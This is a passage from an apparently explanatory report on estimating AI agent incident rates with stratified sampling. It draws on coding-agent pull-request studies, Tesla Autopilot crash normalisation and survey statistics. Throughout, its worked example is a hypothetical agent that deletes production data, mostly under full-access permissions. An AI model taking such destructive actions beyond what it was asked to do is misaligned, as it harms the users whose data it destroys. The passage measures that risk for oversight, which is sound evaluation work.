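In the table, Copilot's and Devin's requests are merged far more often when they have human co-authors. But some projects merge requests more readily than others, so Yu and colleagues next compared requests from the same agent in the same repository (a project's store of code). Only 391 combinations of agent and repository, with 12,301 requests, included requests both with and without human co-authors. Within them, Devin's gap fell from +33.5 points to +1.6, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of Devin's apparent benefit from human co-authors therefore seems to come from differences between projects.

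Copilot's gap barely changed, at +36.2 points. However, 54.5% of its 528 requests without a trailer are marked as unfinished, with "WIP" (work in progress) in the title. The median request without a trailer has one commit, compared with four for requests with a trailer. Adjusting for the number of commits cut the gap to +24.4 points, and comparing only requests with several commits cut it to +4.8.

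That last figure rests on only 38 Copilot requests with several commits and no trailer. Yu and colleagues calculate that, with a group this small, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 points or more. Their p-value of 0.59 implies a 95% interval of roughly −13 to +22 points, so the data are consistent with both a harmful effect and a substantial benefit. Each step made the two groups more alike but left fewer requests to compare.

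It is also unclear whether the last step, restricting to requests with several commits, is an improvement. A person who repairs an agent's draft will usually add a commit, so the number of commits may be partly a result of human involvement. The restriction could then remove some of the benefit the researchers wanted to measure, just as holding permission levels fixed would remove the effect of users' trust. If single-commit requests are abandoned drafts, the restriction is right. We can't tell from the data which is the case, because a trailer doesn't show when the person joined in or how much they did.

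#### Task type and the choice of records

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) controlled for task type, which Yu and colleagues did not, but not for repository. It used 7,156 requests from the same dataset. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features. Codex had a higher acceptance rate than Devin overall (77.9% to 61.6%), but Devin's was higher for test-writing (64.7% to 59.6%). Devin's lead on tests may be due to chance, since only six of the paper's 64 comparisons between agents on a single task type were significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and five of those six concerned bug fixes.

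Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate on documentation, 92.3%, but that is 12 of 13 requests, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 99%.

Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while new features grew by 9.8 percentage points as a share of its work. Pinna and colleagues suggest that the rise may therefore understate Devin's improvement. But even if all the extra feature work had replaced documentation, which was accepted 16 points more often, the shift would have lowered the overall rate by only about 1.6 points.

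The researchers' filter caused a larger shift. They kept only closed pull requests that came from projects with permissive licences and had a comment from someone other than the creator. These conditions are sensible for studying review, but they cut Codex's share of the data from 64.9% to 28%. A pooled figure from the filtered set would therefore describe a quite different mix of agents than one from the full set.

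### The larger follow-up

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, repeated the analysis on a larger version of the dataset, with 71,677 requests up to October 2025 and a sixth agent, Google's Jules. Two of the three also worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication. Codex's share had fallen to 49.6%, and the pooled gap was −21.8 points. The table shows how the gap changes with the method. The fourth row is an average calculated from the paper's published figures for each agent.

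| Method | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| All requests pooled | −21.8 |
| Agents given equal shares, then pooled | −10.0 |
| Codex removed, the rest pooled | +23.7 |
| Average of the six gaps within agents | +10.0 |
| Same agent and same repository | +20.9 |
| Adjusted for agent, task type, size, commits and the repository's past activity | −1.3 to +1.7 |

The second and fourth rows both count the six agents equally, but they have opposite signs because only the fourth row gives the two groups being compared the same mix of agents. In the second row, each agent has an equal share of the whole dataset, but Codex and Jules still supply about 79% of the requests without a trailer and 1% of those with one.

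The last row comes from a method that gives more weight to requests whose trailer status was unusual for their kind, so that the two groups resemble each other. It can't compare kinds of request that almost always or almost never carry a trailer, so the researchers dropped these, using three cut-offs. The strictest left 11,678 requests, or 16% of the data. The estimates were −1.3, +1.1 and +1.7 points, and all three intervals included zero. This adjustment also includes the number of commits, so it too may remove part of a real benefit.

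Stratifying also can't fix a variable that records the wrong thing. In the earlier study, maintainers merged 47.6% of requests when the names on the commits suggested that both the author and the person or program applying the commit were bots, and 82.0% when both appeared to be human. The gap remained after adjusting for commits. But in the follow-up, 35,498 Codex requests count as human by this test and only 10 as bot. Yu and colleagues warn that some agents may use human-looking names and that nobody has checked the labels by hand. A company would have the same problem if it logged "approved by user" whenever an automated classifier approved an action.

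### Merging is a measure of usefulness

None of these figures measures harm. A merge shows that a maintainer found a change good enough to include, but Pinna and colleagues caution that merged code may still contain bugs. Li and colleagues say their dataset leaves questions open, including how often agents' pull requests introduce security vulnerabilities and which merged changes survive without a later reversal or emergency fix.

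When a fault does damage only once the code is in use, merging is closer to an opportunity than to an incident. If two agents write equally faulty code, the one with the higher merge rate will cause more damage. The studies therefore can't show whether human involvement makes agents safer, but they do show, on real records of agents, that a pooled comparison can have the wrong sign and that the first correction can be wrong by 30 points.

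### Crash rates on different roads

In driver assistance, the outcome is a harm and researchers have measured the exposure. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average number of miles between crashes, both with Autopilot on and with a person driving with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) found that, by these figures, cars had 43% fewer crashes per mile on average with Autopilot on, up to March 2021.

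But drivers used Autopilot mostly where crashes are rarer. In a study of Teslas largely around Boston, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In a US study that recorded 3,500 drivers between 2012 and 2014, crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile off freeways as on them.

Each road type is a stratum, and the share of miles driven on it corresponds to the episode mix. The opportunity rate is how often, per mile, a situation arises that could end in a crash, such as a car pulling out at a junction. Propensity is the chance that the driver and the system crash in that situation. Crashes per mile give only the product of the two, so Goodall could not measure them separately. Road type probably affects mainly opportunity, since freeways have no junctions. Driver age probably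 affects mainly propensity, since a new driver is more likely to mishandle the same junction, though young people may also drive at riskier times.

The adjustment takes two steps. In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures gave 23.9 crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles. If f is Autopilot's rate on freeways and its rate elsewhere is 2.01 times as high, then

0.93·f + 0.07·2.01·f = 23.9

This gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Nationally, 28% of miles are on freeways, so Autopilot's rate on the national mix is 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6. Manual driving already had nearly the national mix, so its rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%.

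Over all 11 quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%. In the second and fourth quarters of 2019, Autopilot's adjusted rate is higher than the manual rate.

Adjusting for age raised the reported crash rates by about 11%, because Tesla owners include few of the youngest drivers, who crash most. The adjustment matters when comparing Tesla drivers with the general public, but it has little effect on the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall had one age distribution for all Tesla owners and applied it to both. Goodall could not tell from the owner survey whether younger owners use Autopilot more.

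#### How firm the 10% is

The result depends heavily on the estimate that crashes are 2.01 times as common off freeways as on them. At a ratio of about 2.3, Autopilot's advantage would disappear. The ratio depends on which crashes are counted. Goodall combined severe and police-reportable crashes as the closest match to Tesla's definition, which refers to the deployment of an airbag or other restraint. Counting only airbag crashes would give a ratio of about 0.9 and an advantage of 47%, but the study of 3,500 drivers contained only about nine such crashes, far too few to rely on.

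Goodall also had to assume that the ratio measured for human drivers holds for Autopilot. Until shortly before the study, Tesla recommended the system only for freeways, so it may handle other roads worse than people do. If it does, the adjusted rate would be too low.

*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares Tesla's figures before and after the company revised them in January 2023. The revision changed Autopilot's quarterly crash rates by between −10.8% and +12.7%. Over the 11 quarters, the revised rate for driving without Autopilot averaged 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 48.7 in the old data for driving with active safety features. Applying the same road adjustment to the revised rates would give Autopilot an advantage of about 40% instead of 10%. Goodall could not explain the new comparison group, which resembles cars driven without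 active safety features, although those features are on by default in nearly all Tesla driving.

#### When a software release moves the mix

More recent figures, again from the manufacturer, show the effect of the same adjustment using separate crash counts for each type of road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard prepared to support European approval, covers its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in North America. In the 2025 data, the system had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than people manually driving Teslas with active safety features. Standardizing to the manual drivers' mix of roads reduces the difference to 48%. The system's collision rate was lower on all four types of road.

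Stratifying has the opposite effect when the system is compared with itself over time. Its major collisions per mile fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025. The highway share of its miles also fell, from 68% to 63%, which Tesla attributes to a major software release at the end of 2024. Applying the 2025 road mix to both years gives a 29% fall in collisions per mile. The release apparently led drivers to use the system more on harder roads, so the pooled figure understated the improvement. The 2024 rates are based on only 106 collisions, so the difference between 20% and 29% is uncertain.

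The company acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving complexity. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) made similar criticisms of an earlier release of figures, noting that drivers may choose easier miles for the system, that owners who pay for it may be safer drivers, and that the definition of a highway was unclear. These objections resemble the ones about Devin and Copilot. Stratifying by road type is a good first step, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on within each type.

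### What agents lack

Cars have a standard unit of exposure, the mile. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, used public crash and mileage data from four US states to build separate crash benchmarks for freeways and surface streets. But that split isn't always available. Tesla says US government data don't break out highway driving the way its own data do, so it estimated the split from the proportions in its manually driven cars. The federal order that requires manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving doesn't require them to report miles, so the reports can't yield a crash rate. Catalogues of agent incidents also lack exposure data, so they can't yield an incident rate.

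Agents have no equivalent of the mile, which is the same length in every car, even though a mile on a city street is more dangerous than one on a freeway. The studies discussed so far counted tool calls, chat responses, test runs and pull requests, and these counts depend partly on how an agent works. Suppose two agents make the same ten changes to a project, one in a single pull request and the other in ten, and each introduces one fault. The first has a fault in 100% of its pull requests and the second in 10%, although they did the same work equally well. An episode is a better unit because it follows the user's task, but users also differ in how they divide their work.

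Goodall could apply a ratio from 2012–2014 to cars on the road in 2018–2021 because roads and drivers change slowly, but agents change much faster. In the pull-request data, extending the records from July to October 2025 moved Cursor's gap from +3.7 to −10.6 points and raised Copilot's share from 14.8% to 32.8%. The larger dataset covers a wider range of projects, which may explain some of the change, but a ratio measured on one version of an agent still needs checking before anyone applies it to the next.

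Rare harms make this harder. Goodall cites Kalra and Paddock's calculation that 100 automated cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatal crash rate is no worse than the national average. A car design might stay on the road that long, but the ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI used for its forecasts spanned four models in about eight months. At the example company, ask-first episodes produce only about one deletion every three months, so the company would probably be running a different model by the time it saw one.

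## How to build a stratified estimate

The example company can't wait years for deletions to accumulate, but it can measure the parts of the incident rate within weeks and combine them in seven steps.

1. **Define the harmful action.** The company's own incident policy is the natural source.
2. **Choose the strata** from task type, user population and permission level, using only details that the logs record.
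3. **Find each stratum's share of episodes (w) and opportunity rate (o)** in the usage records.
4. **Measure propensity (p) in each stratum** with controlled tests, preferably staged from opportunities that the logs recorded there.
5. **Multiply within each stratum and add up the results**, R = Σ w·o·p.
6. **Check the total** against a replay of recent traffic or against observed incidents.
7. **Report what the strata leave unmeasured.**

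The fifth step takes minutes. Choosing the strata and dividing the test runs among them take much more judgement.

### Using one definition in the logs and the tests

The tests must define an opportunity the same way the logs do, and an outcome the same way the estimate does. Suppose the logs record an opportunity only when the agent opens a connection to the production database, but the testers count every run in which it holds the credentials. The measured propensity will then be too low to multiply by the logged opportunity rate, because it includes runs in which the agent never connected to the database. If the testers count attempts that an approval step would have stopped, the measured propensity will be too high for an estimate of completed deletions.

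Episode shares can be counted directly, but estimating opportunity rates may require someone to read a sample of episodes. An analyst who reads 500 full-access episodes and finds 100 opportunities has an opportunity rate of 20% with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. That alone adds an error of about 3.6 per 100,000 to the company's incident rate of 42.9 per 100,000. The problem grows as the strata get smaller. In a debate about weighting survey data, *Comment* (2007) points out that treating the sizes of cells (the survey equivalent of strata) as known can be a strong assumption when there are many small ones. The calculations below treat opportunity rates as known, which is reasonable if a script checks every episode for credentials.

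#### When the shares are private

If the vendor publishes a propensity for each stratum, a customer can combine them with its own episode shares and opportunity rates, without needing the vendor's episode mix. This works as long as the vendor's test scenes resemble the customer's opportunities.

A regulator or outside researcher who knows the incident rate in each stratum, but not each stratum's share of episodes, can still calculate a range. In the example, the incident rate per 100,000 episodes is 0.5 in ask-first, 10 in auto-edit and 800 under full access. If they know only that full access makes up between 2% and 15% of episodes, the overall rate is between about 16 and 129 per 100,000. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the full-access share, so that share is the most useful figure to request from the vendor.

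Public conversations are a weaker substitute. Williams and colleagues warn that WildChat, the public collection they replayed, would need to be validated separately for agents. They also can't tell whether it predicts the behavior of other developers' models as well as it predicts that of OpenAI's.

### Choosing the strata

The analyst can start by stratifying by permission level, then add any other variable that predicts both opportunity and propensity.

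Survey statisticians use a similar rule when some people don't respond. They sort people into cells, such as age groups, and weight the answers so that each cell counts according to its true size. In *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, Little and Vartivarian (2005) show that this weighting removes substantial bias only if the cells are related both to who responds and to what they answer. In agent testing, the counterpart of nonresponse is a test suite with too few of some kinds of opportunity.

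Little and Vartivarian would also keep variables that predict only the outcome, because stratifying by them can make an estimate less noisy. For rare harms this benefit is tiny. In the earlier example of Python and Java episodes, where only the propensity differed, stratifying by language would lower the variance of the estimated propensity by about 0.5%, so the company can leave language out. Stratifying by a variable that predicts only opportunity is worse, since it can add noise without removing any bias.

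#### Splitting once more

The analyst can test a variable by splitting a stratum on it and checking whether the total changes. In the earlier version of the company, half of the full-access episodes are database maintenance, which is riskier. With 1,302 test runs on each half, treating the halves separately raises the expected total from 42.9 to 58.9 per 100,000. The standard error of that increase is 3.1, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the analyst should keep the split.

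With only 50 runs on each half, the standard error would be 15.6, about as large as the movement. An unchanged total is therefore evidence against a variable only if the test had enough runs to detect a movement. But about one in twenty irrelevant variables will move the total by more than two standard errors by chance, so an analyst who tries many variables should use new runs to confirm any that move it.

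### Dividing 3,000 trials among the strata

Let a = w·o, the share of all episodes that belong to a stratum and contain an opportunity. If the stratum gets n trials, each on a separately drawn opportunity, the standard error of the estimated incident rate is

SE = √( Σ a²·p·(1−p) / n )

With N trials in total, the standard error is smallest when

n = N · a·√(p(1−p)) / Σ a·√(p(1−p))

A stratum should therefore get more trials if it holds more of the opportunities or if its outcomes vary more from run to run. This rule is called *Neyman allocation*, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran (1977) adjusts the rule for cost by dividing each stratum's term by the square root of its cost per trial. If a full-access trial cost four times as much as the others because it needed a realistic copy of the production system, its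 best share of the trials would fall from 87% to 77%.

The table compares four ways of dividing the 3,000 trials in the example. Its last column uses a formula from *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), in which the variance grows by a factor equal to the sum, over strata, of each stratum's best share squared divided by its actual share.

| Trials in proportion to | Ask-first / auto-edit / full access | Standard error per 100,000 | Trials needed to match the best split |
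|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2,100 / 750 / 150 | 16.0 | 45,300 |
| Nothing (equal numbers) | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 6.2 | 6,900 |
| Opportunities | 159 / 568 / 2,273 | 4.3 | 3,200 |
| The formula | 66 / 330 / 2,604 | 4.1 | 3,000 |

Copying the episode mix puts 70% of the trials where less than 1% of the deletions happen. Cochran gives a similar example, which estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities form one stratum, and their populations have nearly ten times the variance of the others. Ignoring the strata gives a standard error of about 2.4 million people. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its number of cities reduces this to 1.4 million, and taking 12 cities from each reduces it to 1.0 million.

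#### Choosing the split before the propensities are known

The formula requires the propensities, which the trials are supposed to measure. But dividing trials in proportion to opportunities is nearly as good and needs only the usage records. It also does well when the propensities turn out very different from what the testers expected. If the 4% and 0.5% propensities were swapped between full access and ask-first, the proportional split would give a standard error of 2.1, close to the best possible 2.0. The 66/330/2,604 split, based on the wrong propensities, would give 2.6. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study of survey designs between proportional and Neyman allocation, proves that there is a flat region near the optimum, so a rough split is often good enough.

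A company can run a small pilot to improve how it divides its samples among the strata. The pilot results can stay in the final estimate, as *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026) notes in a quantum-computing setting, although the allocation then rests on noisy variance estimates. *TS-Neyman* keeps updating the allocation as results arrive.

A small pilot can easily miss rare harms. Fifty ask-first trials would contain no deletions 78% of the time, and the formula, applied literally, would then give that stratum no more trials. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar risk. It uses a weaker model's answers to predict how much a stronger model's results will vary in each stratum, then adds a constant of 0.75 so that no stratum gets too few samples. With 70 graded answers, this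 method had up to 28% less mean squared error than uniform sampling. However, the tests used knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers. The constant also exceeds 0.5, the highest standard deviation a yes-or-no outcome can have, so the allocation stays fairly close to one based on stratum size alone.

#### More scenes or more runs

The standard errors above assume that every trial uses a new opportunity. Testers usually build a limited number of scenes and run each one many times, which can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows this with 20 tasks run 20 times each. The average result is 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.025 if all 400 runs are treated as independent and 0.073 if the calculation accounts for there being only 20 tasks.

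Suppose that full-access propensity in the example varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, equal to its average. If the testers spread their 2,604 runs over 20 scenes, the standard error of the full-access part of the total is 9.7 per 100,000 instead of 3.8. Unlimited runs of those 20 scenes would lower it only to 8.9. Spreading the same 2,604 runs over 200 scenes would lower it to 4.7, so building more scenes is the better use of the testers' time.

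### When no trial ends in harm

Suppose now that all 3,000 trials are clean. With the earlier limit of 2.3/n, a true rate at the limit would still produce no events in 10% of samples. For a 95% limit, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend 3/n when n is above 30. Their paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, was written as a reminder to surgeons who report no complications.

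If the company pools its trials, the limit on propensity is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Multiplying that by the average opportunity rate of 1.32% gives a limit on the incident rate of 1.3 per 100,000 episodes. If it instead gives three strata 1,000 trials each and adds up their separate limits, the total is 4.0 per 100,000. With thirty strata of 100 trials each, the total is 39.6. A company that used thirty strata and saw no deletions would report a limit close to the true rate of the agent that deletes data in 42.9 episodes per 100,000.

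The pooled limit is tighter because it assumes that propensity is the same everywhere. With equal numbers of trials per permission level, that assumption could hide a higher propensity under full access, which supplies a third of the trials but 76% of the opportunities. The limit for thirty strata is too high because it assumes that all thirty propensities are at their upper limits at once, which would make a completely clean result almost impossible.

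The company can avoid both problems for the total by dividing its trials in proportion to opportunities. The 3,000 trials then have the same mix of strata as its real opportunities. A clean result limits the opportunity-weighted propensity to about 0.1%, so the limit of 1.3 per 100,000 no longer depends on assuming equal propensity across strata. That limit applies only to the current mix. If the company moved to the 55/30/15 mix of permission levels described earlier, the same clean trials would limit the rate only to about 4 per 100,000, because full-access opportunities would be three times as common.

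### Partial pooling

A company also needs estimates for individual strata, for example to decide whether new staff should have full access to migrations. *Partial pooling* estimates each stratum from its own results and, to some extent, those of the others.

The *beta-binomial* model is a common version for outcomes that either happen or don't. If a stratum has x deletions in n trials, its estimated propensity is

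(x + k·m) / (n + k)

Here m is the average propensity across strata, and k is the weight given to that average, measured in trials. k should be larger when the strata differ less. The model pulls estimates toward m most strongly in strata with few trials. With m at 1% and k at 100, a stratum with no deletions in 50 trials gets an estimate of 0.7% instead of zero. One with 3 deletions in 50 trials gets 2.7% instead of 6%, but one with 60 deletions in 1,000 trials, the same raw rate, gets 5.5%.

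In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute recommend this family of models for agent evaluations, where each run can be expensive. They report that the models stay stable with fewer than 20 results per group, and that models which ignore the grouping tend to overstate effects. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that partial pooling is steadier than full pooling or no pooling, especially when groups have unequal numbers of results. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies the beta-binomial model to two simulated AI models answering questions in three tasks. A standard resampling method missed the real difference between the two, partly because one task had few questions. The beta-binomial model reduced the resulting noise by using prior information about the tasks.

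Partial pooling assumes that the strata are *exchangeable*, meaning that before the trials nobody has a reason to expect a higher propensity in one than in another. Permission levels clearly violate this assumption. Suppose the company had only 150 full-access trials, with 6 deletions. The settings above would lower the full-access estimate from 4% to 2.8%, and its contribution to the total from 40 to 28 per 100,000. The model would pull the estimate for the most dangerous stratum toward those for the safe ones, removing much of the covariance that the strata were meant to capture.

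The remedy is to pool only among strata that seem alike, such as task types within one permission level. The analyst can also include permission level in the model as a predictor, so that each stratum's estimate moves toward the average for its own level. Either way, the analyst has to choose starting assumptions about m and k. Luettgau and colleagues list this choice as a degree of freedom that conventional tests don't have, though they also see it as a way to make assumptions explicit. With only a few strata, the data provide little information about k, so the analyst should show how the total changes under several values.

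### Noise or bias

Researchers disagree about how finely to divide the data. Some favor many strata because pooling causes a bias that, as Little and Vartivarian show, makes up a growing share of the error as the sample grows. Others favor few strata because most test budgets are small, and a nearly unbiased estimate can be so noisy that a biased one is usually closer to the truth.

Splitting is worthwhile when it reduces the squared bias by more than it increases the variance, because the *mean squared error* is the sum of the two. If the bias is half the standard error, it makes the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) only 12% larger than the standard error alone, and more trials are the best way to improve the estimate. If the two are equal, the typical error is 41% larger. If the bias is twice the standard error, it accounts for 80% of the mean squared error, and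 quadrupling the number of trials would lower the typical error by only about 8%.

In the example, a test suite with equal numbers of trials at each permission level gives a pooled estimate of 24.2, which is 18.7 too low. With 3,000 trials, the pooled estimate has a standard error of 3.2 and the stratified estimate has one of 6.2. The stratified estimate is still much more accurate, with a typical error of 6.2 against 18.9 for the pooled estimate. The two methods would be equally accurate at about 250 trials, and pooling would be more accurate with fewer.

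Splitting full access by task type passes the same test at 3,000 trials, because it removes a bias of 16 per 100,000 while raising the standard error only from 4.1 to 6.1. If the bias were only 2 per 100,000, with the same added noise, the split would not be worthwhile until about 15,000 trials.

Little and Vartivarian argue that the trade-off between bias and variance is often milder than people think, because weighting can reduce both. But they assume that outcomes vary equally in every cell, which isn't true of rare harms. A 4% propensity gives almost eight times the variance of a 0.5% one. In the example, the full-access results get the most weight and are also the noisiest, so stratifying nearly doubles the standard error.

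An analyst doesn't know the true bias, but Little and Vartivarian estimate its square by squaring the difference between the pooled and weighted estimates and subtracting the part that chance would produce. They then use whichever estimate has the lower estimated mean squared error, which did somewhat better than always weighting in their simulations. For the split by task type, the difference is 16.0 with a standard error of 3.1, which implies a bias of about 15.7.

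Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but a company deciding whether to widen an agent's access may reasonably consider underestimates worse. If opportunity and propensity rise together, pooling results from an evenly spread test suite will understate the risk, so the company may prefer a noisier estimate that isn't systematically low.

### Checking the total

An estimate of 42.9 per 100,000 predicts about 43 deletions in a month of 100,000 episodes. If deletions are independent, chance would typically move the monthly count by 6.5, and the estimate has a standard error of 4.1. With both sources of error, the count would typically differ from the prediction by about 7.7. The product of averages, 10.6, would fail this check in the first month. If the estimate missed the split by task type, the month would have about 59 deletions. That is above the prediction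 by only about twice the typical difference, so it would take several months of logs to be confident that something was wrong.

For the harms that matter most, the company will usually observe no cases, which is consistent with almost any small estimate. It can run the same procedure on a milder and more common action, such as unrequested changes to production settings, and compare that estimate with the logs. A match would show that the strata and opportunity counts are sound, but not that the propensity for deletion is right.

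Another check is to replay recent traffic and sort the results into the same strata. If the two estimates disagree, the strata where they differ suggest where to look for the problem. Scaling the whole estimate to match the observed count would be a mistake, because the correction would be wrong as soon as the mix of strata changed.

### Reporting what remains inside the strata

The final estimate still leaves out any covariance within strata. The analyst can't measure the effect of an unrecorded variable but can calculate how strong that effect would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) develops this approach for surveys.

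Within a stratum, the bias factor is again 1 + r·CVo·CVp. For the split by task type under full access, the coefficients of variation are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 1, so the factor is 1.4 and the stratum's contribution rises from 40 to 56 per 100,000. A hidden variable with half those coefficients of variation and the same correlation would add 4 per 100,000 to the original 40. Comparing a hidden variable with a measured one gives readers a sense of scale.

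Testers can also measure part of the hidden variation in propensity directly. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats different system prompts, instruction formats and other settings as separate test questions, and estimates how much a system's results vary between them from a small number of trials. Applying this method to deletions would give an estimate of CVp within a stratum, but CVo would have to come from the logs.

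The published estimate should therefore include the definition of the harmful action, the date of the episode mix, and each stratum's w, o and p with the number of scenes and runs behind it. A customer whose staff use full access in 15% of episodes instead of 5% could then substitute its own shares and calculate its own rate without asking the vendor to rerun anything.
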